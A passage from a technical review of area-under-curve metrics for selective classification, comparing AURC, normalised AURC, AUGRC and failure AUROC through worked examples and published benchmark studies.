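With the ideal ordering, all the errors come last, so selective risk is zero up to coverage 1 − e and (c − (1 − e))/c at any higher coverage c. Integrating this from c = 1 − e to c = 1 gives the smallest AURC that any score could achieve with the same predictions:

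AURC* = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

At e = 0.2, the formula gives 0.0215. It assumes a large test set. With ten items and errors at positions 9 and 10, the exact value is 0.0311. The gap is roughly e/(2n) for n items, so it is negligible for large test sets. For a classifier that was wrong on about 29% of 10,000 images, Geifman and colleagues calculated 0.04802 from the exact sum and 0.04800 from the formula.

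An AURC is hard to interpret without the model's error rate. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) points out that a value of 0.05 could come from a random ordering or an ideal one. A model that is wrong on 5% of inputs has an expected AURC of 0.05 if its confidence score orders them at random, and a model that is wrong on 30% has the same AURC if its score orders them perfectly.

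*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a similar example with two models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. By the formulas above, their areas are 0.05 and 0.23. (The paper gives 0.12 for the second model, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) The first model has a much better AURC, but an investor who needs predictions for only a third of the shares would do better with the second, which makes no mistakes at that coverage.

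### Excess and normalised AURC

Geifman and colleagues tried to isolate the quality of the ordering by subtracting the unavoidable part:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC*.

An ideal ordering has zero excess area at any accuracy, but the excess for other orderings still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues show this with two models that each assign the same confidence to every answer, so their scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model that is right on 20% of inputs has an excess area of about 0.32, while the one that is right on 80% has an excess area of about 0.18.

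The difference arises because the distance between a random and an ideal ordering changes with the error rate. That distance is

e − AURC* = −(1 − e) ln(1 − e),

which is 0.049 at e = 0.05, 0.179 at e = 0.2 and 0.347 at e = 0.5. It peaks at 0.368 when e is about 0.63 and then falls. A model with few errors has little room for a large excess, however badly it orders them.

Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the excess by this distance:

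normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (e − AURC*).

The result is 0 for an ideal ordering and 1, on average, for a random one. It can exceed 1 if confident answers are wrong too often. In the ten-item example, using the exact ideal value for ten items, the three measures are:

| Model | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.203 | 0.172 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.70 |

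By this measure, A's score is slightly worse than random because of its error at position 2.

Normalising can change what results appear to mean. Geifman and colleagues reported the excess AURC of the highest class probability on four image datasets. It was larger on the hard datasets than on the easy ones, which they took as evidence that excess AURC is a useful measure. The last column below divides their figures by the difference between the random and ideal AURC, using their classifiers' reported error rates.

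| Dataset | Error rate | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.5% | 0.0042 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 6.4% | 0.0048 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 29.2% | 0.0510 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30.4% | 0.0997 | 0.40 |

The excess is almost 11 times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but the normalised area is less than three times as large, so most of the increase in the excess came from the higher error rate. The error rates on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are nearly equal, so the difference between those two came mainly from much worse ordering on ImageNet.

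*When should we trust the annotation?*, a study of mass spectra, uses the same normalised measure but calls it relative AURC. Its model ranks candidate molecules for each spectrum. Under a strict criterion, the model succeeds if it ranks the right molecule first, which it did for 13.1% of spectra. Under a lenient one, the right molecule only has to be among the first 20, as it was for 47.6%. With the same confidence score, the normalised AURC was 0.347 under the strict criterion and 0.359 under the lenient one. By the formulas above, these correspond to raw areas of about 0.69 and 0.30. The score orders the predictions about equally well under both criteria, although the raw areas make it look far better under the lenient one.

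Cattelan and Silva describe the normalised area as insensitive to accuracy, which is nearly but not exactly true. Suppose that right answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that wrong answers lean towards low scores, with density 2(1 − u) at score u. A right answer then outranks a wrong one two times out of three, whatever the error rate. For a large test set, the areas are:

| Error rate | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
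|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.504 |
| 0.20 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.519 |
| 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.193 | 0.557 |

The excess grows almost eightfold, while the normalised area grows by about a tenth. Normalising removes most of the effect of accuracy, but small differences in normalised area between models with very different error rates may still be due to accuracy.

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to adjust each model's confidence score and 45,000 to evaluate it. After the adjustment, more accurate models still tended to have a lower normalised AURC, and Cattelan and Silva conclude that better classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. Normalised AURC would itself produce a weak trend in the same direction, so part of the pattern may be an artefact. They also found that sorting the adjusted models by raw AURC gave almost the same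 order as sorting them by accuracy. When every model's confidence score is reasonably good, ranking by AURC may therefore add little to ranking by accuracy.

### Estimating the area from a sample

The AURC computed on a test set is only an estimate of the model's AURC on the whole population of inputs. Zhou and colleagues show that this estimate is generally biased. An item's weight depends on its rank in the sample, which only approximates its percentile in the population. On average, the sample weight is too high for items with low confidence and too low for items with high confidence. A good confidence score gives most errors low confidence, so a small test set will tend to overstate the AURC of a model with such a score.

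The weights at the top of the list are also the noisiest. For an item at population percentile β, the mean squared error of the sample weight is roughly β / (n(1 − β) + 1). With 1,000 test items, the typical error is about 0.03 at the median, where the true weight is 0.69, and about 0.7 at percentile 0.999, where the true weight is 6.9.

The estimate as a whole still converges to the population value. Zhou and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), provided the squared loss has a finite average. This bound shrinks slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√n, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 test items reduces it by a factor of 7.7 instead of 10.

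Experiments to test the theory compared the AURC of random batches of 8 to 1,024 test items with that of the full test set. They used image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and language models that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews. The estimates moved closer to the full-set value as the batches grew. The full-set value is itself an estimate, so these experiments show how much error a small sample adds, but not how much remains in a test set of ordinary size.

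The experiments also covered an approximation called the SELE score, which Franc and colleagues designed to be easier to optimise than AURC when training a confidence score. It replaces AURC's weight −ln(1 − G) with G, which makes it equal to AUGRC. The SELE score did not converge to AURC as the batches grew, and sometimes moved further away. Franc and colleagues had stated that AURC never exceeds twice the SELE score. Zhou and colleagues refute this with an example of five items in which only the most confident prediction is wrong. AURC is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or about 0.457, while twice the SELE score is 0.4.

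### Conventions that change the value

Programs that report an "AURC" do not all compute the same thing. The mean over k = 1 to n is the most common definition, but some programs join the points with straight lines and measure the area beneath them. The original formula from Geifman and colleagues accepts only items whose confidence is strictly above the threshold, with each observed confidence used once as the threshold. Read literally, it leaves out full coverage and includes an empty set, whose risk is undefined. Their formula for the ideal ordering does include full coverage, so this was probably a slip, but a programmer could easily copy it. For the ten-item example, the conventions give:

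| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over k = 1 to 10 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.149 |
| Straight lines from coverage 0.1 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.139 |
| The same, divided by the width of 0.9 | 0.214 | 0.055 | 0.155 |
| Strict threshold, empty set counted as zero risk | 0.183 | 0.035 | 0.129 |

The models keep their order, but B's area nearly doubles between the lowest and highest values. With 10,000 items, these differences usually shrink to a few hundred-thousandths.

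Mixing conventions can also distort the excess. If an evaluator computes B's AURC as a mean over ten items but takes the ideal value from the large-sample formula, B gets an excess of 0.014 even though its ordering is perfect.

Ties can matter in a test set of any size. Suppose again that model C gives the same score to its predictions at positions 4, 5 and 6. Averaging over all orders of the tied items gives an AURC of 0.172. Zhou and colleagues' finite-sample formula accepts all three items together and counts the resulting risk three times, giving 0.196. Franc and colleagues break ties by each item's index in the dataset.

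Papers also differ in the loss and units they use. Zhou and colleagues report some areas with cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct class approaches zero. Such an area can exceed 1, and subtracting it from 1 does not give AUACC. Traub and colleagues multiply their areas by 1,000, and Chen and colleagues report AUACC as a percentage. Anyone comparing areas from different papers should, where possible, recompute them all from the stored predictions with the same program.

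## Choosing between area measures

AURC combines a model's accuracy with the quality of its confidence ordering, and researchers disagree about whether it combines them well. Many papers instead report failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random ordering scores 0.5 on average and an ideal ordering scores 1. Failure AUROC is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which here plots the share of wrong answers a threshold withholds against the share of right answers it withholds.

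Failure AUROC can look too good when errors are rare, as *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in 10,000, and a threshold withholds 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. That is a good point on an ROC curve, but only 90 of the 1,080 withheld answers, or 8%, are wrong. Some evaluators therefore use the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of withheld answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are withheld.

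### When the classifiers differ

Both measures can mislead when the models make different predictions. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. They made worse versions of it by changing some of its least confident correct answers to wrong ones, leaving everything else unchanged. A version with more of these errors can't be more accurate at any threshold, so the correct ranking is known in advance. The figures below are percentages.

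| Extra errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Precision-recall area | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

The version with 300 extra errors scores best of the four on failure AUROC and precision-recall area. Only AURC ranks them correctly. Excess AURC also ranks them incorrectly, because subtracting the ideal area leaves 0.33% for the original network and 0.30% for the worst version.

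The same thing happens in the ten-item example if model A's right answer at position 9 becomes wrong. A's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70, but its failure AUROC rises from 0.56 to 0.71 because the new error ranks below every right answer. Its AURC worsens from 0.203 to 0.224.

The choice of measure can also reverse a research finding. When Ding and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the larger networks had a lower precision-recall area but a better AURC. They made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were confident. Reporting only the precision-recall area would have made the larger networks look worse for selective prediction.

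AURC and failure AUROC often rank two equally accurate models in the same order. Ding and colleagues prove that if one such model's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's at every point, its risk-coverage curve is too, and vice versa. The two measures can therefore rank them differently only if the models' curves cross.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* also recommended AURC over failure AUROC, on the grounds that classifiers make different errors, so their confidence scores are tested on different sets of errors. Three of its four authors later joined Traub in arguing against AURC.

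### Selective risk and generalized risk

Traub and colleagues agree that a measure for ranking selective predictors should reflect both accuracy and ordering. They set out five requirements:

- Task alignment: the measure depends on both accuracy and the quality of the ordering.
- Monotonicity: improving either one while the other stays fixed always improves the measure.
- Ranking interpretability: the measure judges an ordering by how many swaps separate it from the ideal one.
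- Score flexibility: the measure works with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
- Error flexibility: the measure works with losses other than right-or-wrong scoring.

Failure AUROC does not measure accuracy, so it fails the task alignment and monotonicity requirements. It also works only with right-or-wrong scoring. AURC meets the requirements for task alignment and score flexibility, but Traub and colleagues argue that it fails those for monotonicity and ranking interpretability because it gives too much weight to confident errors.

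They trace the problem to averaging selective risk, which is what a patient would want to know after receiving an automatic diagnosis. A hospital planning the whole service might instead ask how many of all its patients will receive a wrong automatic diagnosis. Generalized risk answers that question:

generalized risk = total loss on accepted predictions / all inputs = coverage × selective risk

At coverage 0.2, model A has accepted two of its ten answers, and one of the two is wrong. Its selective risk is 0.5, but its generalized risk is 0.1 because that measure divides the accepted errors by all ten answers. Selective risk can fall as coverage grows, but generalized risk never does. At full coverage, generalized risk equals the model's ordinary error rate. AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk curve, and lower is better. With right-or-wrong scoring, it lies between 0 and 1/2.

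### Deriving AUGRC from two random items

Draw two test items independently and use the confidence of the first as the threshold. This amounts to choosing the coverage uniformly at random, so AUGRC is the probability that the model gets the second item wrong and still accepts it. Write acc for accuracy and assume that different items have different scores. There are two ways this can happen:

1. The first item is right and the second is wrong, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The model accepts the second item if it has the higher confidence, which has probability 1 − failure AUROC.
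2. Both items are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)². Either is equally likely to have the higher confidence, so the model accepts the second with probability 1/2.

Adding the two cases gives the formula of Traub and colleagues:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

AUGRC is half the probability that two random items are either both wrong or a wrong one ranked above a right one. "Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" omits the half when it describes AUGRC in words. The half is needed because one item in each pair sets the threshold, and a pair that meets the description counts towards AUGRC for only one of the two choices of that item.

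The formula makes AUGRC easier to interpret than AURC. An ideal ordering removes the first term and leaves (1 − acc)²/2, while a random ordering gives (1 − acc)/2 on average. Subtracting the ideal value from AUGRC and dividing by the difference between the random and ideal values gives 2 × (1 − failure AUROC), which does not depend on accuracy. Normalised AURC is only approximately independent of accuracy.

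AUGRC also satisfies monotonicity. Let F be the failure AUROC. The derivative of AUGRC is −acc(1 − acc) with respect to F and −[acc(1 − F) + F(1 − acc)] with respect to accuracy. Both are negative when accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, so improving either factor always lowers AUGRC. AUGRC also passes the test of Ding and colleagues, because turning a right answer into a wrong one without changing the confidence ranking always raises it.

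### The two measures on the ten-item example

Models A and C are equally accurate, so any difference between them comes from how they rank their answers. Pairing each of A's two errors with each of its eight right answers gives 16 pairs. The right answer ranks higher in one of the eight pairs that involve the error at position 2, and in all eight that involve the error at position 10, so A's failure AUROC is 9/16, or 0.5625. For C, the right answer ranks higher in 8 of 16 pairs, so its failure AUROC is 0.5.

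| Model | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.5625 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.70 | 1.0000 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.5000 | 0.100 | 0.149 | 0.70 |

B is best by both areas, but they rank A and C differently. A has the same accuracy as C and a higher failure AUROC, yet its AURC is much worse, which is the violation of monotonicity that Traub and colleagues describe. By normalised AURC, A's ordering is slightly worse than random, although its failure AUROC is above chance. C's failure AUROC is exactly at chance, but its normalised AURC is well below 1, which is better than random.

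A's error at position 2 causes the disagreement. Swapping a wrong answer with a right one just below it lowers AUGRC by 1/n², or 0.01 for ten items, wherever the pair is in the list. A needs seven such swaps to reach the ideal ordering and C needs eight, so their AUGRCs differ by 0.01. AURC depends much more on the top of the list. In a test set of 10,000 items, an error on the most confident item counts in AURC about 14 times as much as an error at the median, compared with twice as much in AUGRC.

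The curves of A and C cross, with C more accurate at coverages from 0.2 to 0.4 and A more accurate from 0.6 to 0.9. The two area measures weight these ranges differently. AURC gives every coverage the same weight, as Franc and colleagues point out, whereas AUGRC weights selective risk by coverage and so gives every accepted answer the same weight. Across the ten coverages, each model accepts 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 answers, counting an answer again each time it is accepted. Of these, 6 are wrong for B, 10 for A and 11 for C, so the models rank in the same order as they do by AUGRC.

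This also shows that monotonicity isn't a neutral test. Traub and colleagues use failure AUROC to decide which ordering is better. If they had used normalised AURC instead, C would have the better ordering and AUGRC would be the measure that violates monotonicity. Failure AUROC and normalised AURC both improve whenever a wrong answer moves down the list past a right one, but they differ in how much a move near the top counts compared with one near the bottom.

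### Computing AUGRC on a finite test set

The values above come from joining the points of the generalized risk curve with straight lines, starting from zero risk at zero coverage. An error at position j then contributes (n − j + 1/2)/n² to the area. This convention, which Kuboyama uses, agrees exactly with the two-item formula, even for small test sets.

Taking the mean of the generalized risk at coverages 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 gives slightly larger values than joining the points with straight lines: 0.10 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.11 for C. Each error adds an extra 1/(2n²), so the mean penalises models with more errors and can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model of ten items is wrong only at position 2, and another is wrong at positions 7 to 10. Their AUGRCs are 0.085 and 0.080 with straight lines, which makes the second model better, but 0.09 and 0.10 with the mean, which makes the first better.

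The appendix of Traub and colleagues' paper has a sign error in the formula for the contribution of a single mistake. The formula is given as (n − j − 1)/n², which is negative for a mistake in last place. Under the convention of taking the mean, it should be (n − j + 1)/n².

### Does the choice change real rankings?

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, first by AURC and then by AUGRC. For each dataset, they drew 500 bootstrap samples, which are test sets of the original size drawn with replacement from the original items, then ranked the scores on each sample and averaged the ranks. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests showed that the rankings under each measure were mostly stable across the samples, so the difference is unlikely to come from the chance selection of test items.

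The choice of measure matters, but less than the headline result suggests, because that result also reflects differences in the methods' settings. Some methods have settings that the researchers chose on separate validation data, and they chose them separately for each measure. On BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet, one score ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC. When both rankings used the settings selected with AUGRC, the same score tied for first under AURC. With these shared settings and the original test sets instead of bootstrap samples, the same three scores led under both measures on four of the six datasets. The top three changed only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the house-number dataset.

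The clearest case against AURC is a comparison of two methods on CIFAR-10. One, Deep Gamblers, trains a network with an extra output for withholding its answer. The other runs a network several times with random parts switched off and uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities as its score. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but a worse AURC. Among all 13 scores, it ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the entropy score ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

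A few errors produced this reversal. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors on the test set, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 0.27. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC partly penalised the model for faults in the test labels.

An evaluator who uses AURC can check with little effort how much wrong labels affect it by reviewing each model's most confident errors, removing any that are plainly mislabeled, and recomputing the area. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator should remove the same items for every model.

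### When confident errors deserve more weight

Some researchers have kept AURC because they want confident errors to count heavily. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested 16 confidence scores on Android apps over 30 months. They considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC as their main measure because a confident error is still accepted under a strict threshold, so no analyst reviews it. The scores ranked similarly under both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings).

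This reasoning is sound for a system that will use only its most confident answers, such as those on the clearest tenth of a laboratory's slides. One confident error then lowers the accuracy of the automatic results far more than it would at high coverage. In the ten-item example, C is a better choice than A for a user who needs a coverage of 0.4, because C makes no errors there and A gets one answer in four wrong. AURC ranks the two models correctly for this user, but AUGRC doesn't.

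It is less convincing for the malware study's own deployment test. The threshold was set to refer 400 apps a month to analysts, about 12% of arrivals, so coverage was around 88%. At that coverage, the system accepts errors from both the top 1% and the middle of the confidence ranking, and they do equal harm. Herzog and colleagues also measured performance on the accepted apps directly, which is better evidence about that deployment than either area.

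Half of AURC's weight falls on coverages above 0.5, even when only confident answers matter, so averaging over the relevant range alone is again better. From coverage 0.1 to 0.5, the mean selective risk is 0.257 for A and 0.040 for C, a much clearer difference than the one between their AURCs. Traub and colleagues similarly suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages are irrelevant. If the coverage is fixed in advance, selective and generalized risk rank models the same way because they differ only by a constant factor.

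A weakness of AUGRC is that accuracy can dominate it. At an accuracy of 0.80 and a failure AUROC of 0.80, AUGRC is 0.052. Raising accuracy to 0.90 with failure AUROC unchanged lowers AUGRC to 0.023. To get the same improvement from a better confidence score at the original accuracy, failure AUROC would have to rise to 0.98. With right-or-wrong scoring, accuracy and failure AUROC completely determine AUGRC, so it helps to report both beside it to show which one produced a difference.

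### F1-retention area and DS-AURC

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) had already used the generalized risk curve in *Shifts*, where they called it an error-retention curve. It plots the average error over a whole dataset when an expert replaces the least confident predictions with perfect answers. They too warned that the area could reflect accuracy more than the quality of the confidence score, particularly when most errors are of similar size.

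The F1-retention area is the average F1 score over all coverages, and higher is better. Accepting an answer counts as predicting that it is good enough, for instance that a temperature forecast is within one degree. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are good enough and the share of all good-enough answers that the model accepts.

The F1-retention area can be lower for a more accurate model. Traub and colleagues show that with an ideal ordering, the area is 2 × acc × [1 + ln((1 + 1/acc)/4)]. It rises until accuracy reaches about 0.56, where the area is 0.71, and then falls to 0.61 for a model that is always right. The measure is therefore unsuitable for ranking models of different accuracy.

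DS-AURC is a newer variant for systems that may receive inputs unlike anything in their training data. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the predicted label is right. The system answers only if each score meets its own threshold. Coverage counts only familiar inputs, and any accepted unfamiliar input counts as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC computes the area from the lowest selective risk available at each coverage.

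On ImageNet mixed with very different unfamiliar images, the highest class probability alone had an AURC of 0.098. Adding a score based on distance to the nearest training examples gave a DS-AURC of 0.079. The improvement was smaller, from 0.241 to 0.229, when the unfamiliar images were more like the training classes.

DS-AURC can never be worse than the AURC of either score alone, because the system can always set the other threshold low enough to have no effect. But it uses the test labels to pick the best thresholds, which makes it optimistic. Li and colleagues also chose thresholds in advance on different data and measured F1. The two-score system reached 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single score. Thresholds chosen on the test set itself would have given 31.9%, so the second score still helped, but most of the gain available in hindsight was lost.

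### Which measure to report

Researchers still use different area measures. In 2026, Gogulapati reported AURC alongside failure AUROC, while Kuboyama used AUGRC. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* describes the objection to AURC but still develops estimators for it.

AUGRC is the better default for comparing different classifiers when their operating coverage is unknown. It combines accuracy and ordering in a way readers can check, and a few mislabelled images can't dominate it. AURC is preferable when very low coverages matter as much as high ones and the labels are clean. *UtilityBench* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong scoring, neither measure reflects how serious an error is.

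| Measure | What it rewards | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | Ranking right answers above wrong ones, regardless of accuracy | Comparing confidence scores for the same predictions, or tracking whether a score is getting worse over time |
| Precision-recall area for errors | Withholding answers that are mostly wrong | Comparing scores for the same predictions when errors are rare and reviews are expensive |
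| AURC | Accuracy and good ordering, with heavy penalties for confident errors | Low coverages matter as much as high ones, and the labels are reliable |
| Normalised AURC | Good ordering, especially near the top of the list | Studying the confidence score, with accuracy reported separately |
| AUGRC | Accuracy and good ordering, with equal weight on every misordered pair | Comparing different classifiers when the coverage is unknown |
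| F1-retention area | Accepting good answers while withholding bad ones | Comparing scores for the same predictions, never models of different accuracy |
| DS-AURC | Two scores that work well together | Unfamiliar inputs are likely, with a separate test of thresholds chosen in advance |
| Selective risk at one coverage | Few errors among the answers actually used | The coverage is known |

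## Comparing models by their curves

Two models with similar areas can suit very different users, and their curves show where each does better. An evaluator can compare the curves in six steps:

1. Run every model on the same test items. Otherwise an easier test set can pass for a better model.
2. Treat every model alike in handling ties, choosing the range of coverages and computing areas.
3. Plot the curves before calculating any area.
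4. Look for dominance. One model dominates another if its selective accuracy is at least as high at every coverage and higher at one or more.
5. If neither model dominates, find the coverages where the curves cross.
6. Restrict the comparison to the coverages the application will use, for instance by averaging selective risk over those alone, as Galil and colleagues suggest.

If one model dominates another, AURC and AUGRC rank it higher, as does any other average that gives every coverage some weight. Failure AUROC can still rank the other model higher, because this metric doesn't measure accuracy.

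### Crossings in the ten-item example

None of the three models in the ten-item example dominates another:

| Pair | First model more accurate | Tie | Second model more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4, 0.9 | 1.0 |

A laboratory that has to automate nine cases in ten should choose A, because A gets eight of the nine right and B gets only seven. If its specialists can handle three cases in ten, leaving seven to the model, it should choose B, which makes no mistakes on those seven, while A makes one.

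The choice also depends on the accuracy a user requires. If accuracy must be at least 0.85, A can answer 90% of cases, B 80% and C 40%. If every answer must be correct, B can answer 70%, C 40% and A 10%.

The areas don't show at which coverages each model is better. B's lower AURC combines a gain of 0.159 over A at coverages from 0.2 to 0.7 with a loss of 0.021 at 0.9 and 1.0, for a net gain of 0.138. Only the loss matters to the laboratory that automates nine cases in ten, because it works at a coverage of 0.9.

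### Three relations between curves

Nadeem and colleagues wrote the founding account of this kind of comparison. They worked with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and wanted to know whether the best classifier without a reject option is also the best with one. They described three relations between two curves:

- Crossing curves swap places at some rejection rate, so the better classifier depends on how many cases the user can withhold.
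- Diverging curves start close together and separate as the classifiers withhold more. Ordinary accuracy can't tell such classifiers apart.
- Evenly spaced curves keep roughly the same distance throughout, so ordinary accuracy picks the right classifier.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) gives an example of diverging curves. Across all items, the language models Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal accuracy, at 92.7% and 92.4%. On the 30% of items where each model was most confident, accuracy was 98.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 96.8% for GPT-5.4.

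Nadeem and colleagues compared five classifiers: linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, support vector machines with a linear and a radial kernel, and random forests. Most of their experiments used simulated data with 20 informative features and 380 irrelevant ones. They trained each classifier on 50, 100 or 200 examples, tested it on 10,000, and averaged the curves over 100 repetitions. In one of these experiments, the radial support vector machine was about 87% accurate and the random forest 85% when neither rejected any cases, but the random forest was more accurate once both rejected half of them.

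The paper counts 90 simulated experiments, although its tables give no results for two of them. At least one pair of curves crossed in 43 experiments, at least one diverged in 64, and at least one was evenly spaced in 22. Five classifiers form ten pairs, so the same experiment can appear in more than one count. The counts show that an evaluator who compares several classifiers should expect a crossing fairly often, but they don't give the share of all pairs that cross. With such large test sets and so many repetitions, chance is unlikely to explain most of the crossings.

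Nadeem and colleagues also used three real datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Relations they report |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphoid cancer | 58 patients, 19 others | Four crossings, one diverging pair |
| Colon cancer | 39 patients, 23 others | Five crossings |
| Breast cancer | 115 patients with a good prognosis, 180 with a poor one | Several diverging pairs, one evenly spaced pair |

These results are weaker evidence because the two datasets where curves cross have only 77 and 62 samples, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the curves. It also draws every curve to 100% accuracy at full rejection, so the curves converge at that end by convention.

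A user who knows the required accuracy can choose the classifier whose curve reaches it at the lowest rejection rate. A user who knows the acceptable rejection rate can choose the classifier whose curve is highest at that rate.

A group at the University of Exeter had already compared classifiers with a reject option when the paper stated that nobody had yet published such a comparison. In *Confidence in classification*, Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues plotted the share of all test items a classifier answered wrongly (its generalized risk) against the share it rejected. They credited Battiti and Colla (1994) with showing that classifiers need to be compared over a range of rejection rates.

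Krzanowski and colleagues compared three versions of a classifier that labels each case by its most similar training examples. The most flexible version had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on five of seven datasets. The plots clearly supported the expected ranking on only one dataset, which had 256 test items. On two datasets with 70 and 89 test items, the curves crossed so often that the group drew no conclusion and blamed the small samples.

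On the Ionosphere dataset, the ranking reversed. The most flexible version was 98.0% accurate, against 94.7% for the other two, but had the worst curve over most of the range. Confidence alone can't explain this, because a model that is wrong on 2.0% of all items can't have a generalized risk above 2.0% at any threshold, yet the plot's error axis starts at 4%. The plot and the accuracy figures must come from different predictions, perhaps because one counts the votes of many sampled classifiers and the other averages their probabilities. Confidence can change a ranking, but this example is poor evidence for that.

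### 523 image classifiers

Galil and colleagues compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, using the highest class probability as the confidence score. One vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network of a different design, did not reach either accuracy at any coverage. ImageNet's standard evaluation set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of the 99% accuracy at 47% coverage is below 0.1 percentage points, too small for chance to explain the gap between the two models.

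EfficientNet-V2-XL also shows how both accuracy and AURC can mislead. It beat a smaller transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, on both metrics, but a user who needed 95% accuracy could use only the smaller model, which exceeded that accuracy at every coverage below 50%.

The study also compared pairs of models that differed in only one part of their training. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, improved failure AUROC in almost every pair. Temperature scaling usually improved it too, which is possible because changing the temperature can reorder inputs by confidence when there are more than two classes. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off, consistently made failure AUROC worse.

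Later work changed the interpretation of these results. Cattelan and Silva kept the classifiers fixed and replaced only their confidence scores. They centred each image's raw outputs, divided them by a measure of their overall size that they tuned on labelled images, and used the largest result as the confidence. The table gives the coverage at which three of the models make errors on 2% of accepted images:

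| Model | Highest class probability | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | 61.9% | – |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Not reachable | 55.3% |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 36.2% | – |

EfficientNet-V2-XL was unusable at this error rate with its original score, but with the tuned score it did much better than the smaller transformer had without tuning. Tuning also removed the severe failures in the other classifiers tested. Galil and colleagues' ranking of architectures therefore describes how the models perform with their original scores, not how well they could perform with better ones. The distillation result relies on the same original scores, so it may not hold after tuning.

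Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing was one likely cause of the poor scores. Many of the underperforming models had used this method, which trains a classifier to give a little probability to every wrong class. To isolate its effect, they trained networks from scratch and varied only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced errors at high coverage but increased them at lower coverage, so the curves crossed. At a target error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the networks with smoothing could answer almost no inputs. A developer who chose training settings by accuracy alone could therefore pick the worse model for selective prediction.

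Anyone comparing models should tune each one's score on separate labelled data first, unless users will have to take the scores as they come.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of building a selective classifier instead of finished models. It tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, at seven target coverages from 0.70 to 0.99, while earlier comparisons had covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. Each method's score was its selective error divided by the error of always predicting the most common class, so a lower score is better and 1 means no improvement on that guess.

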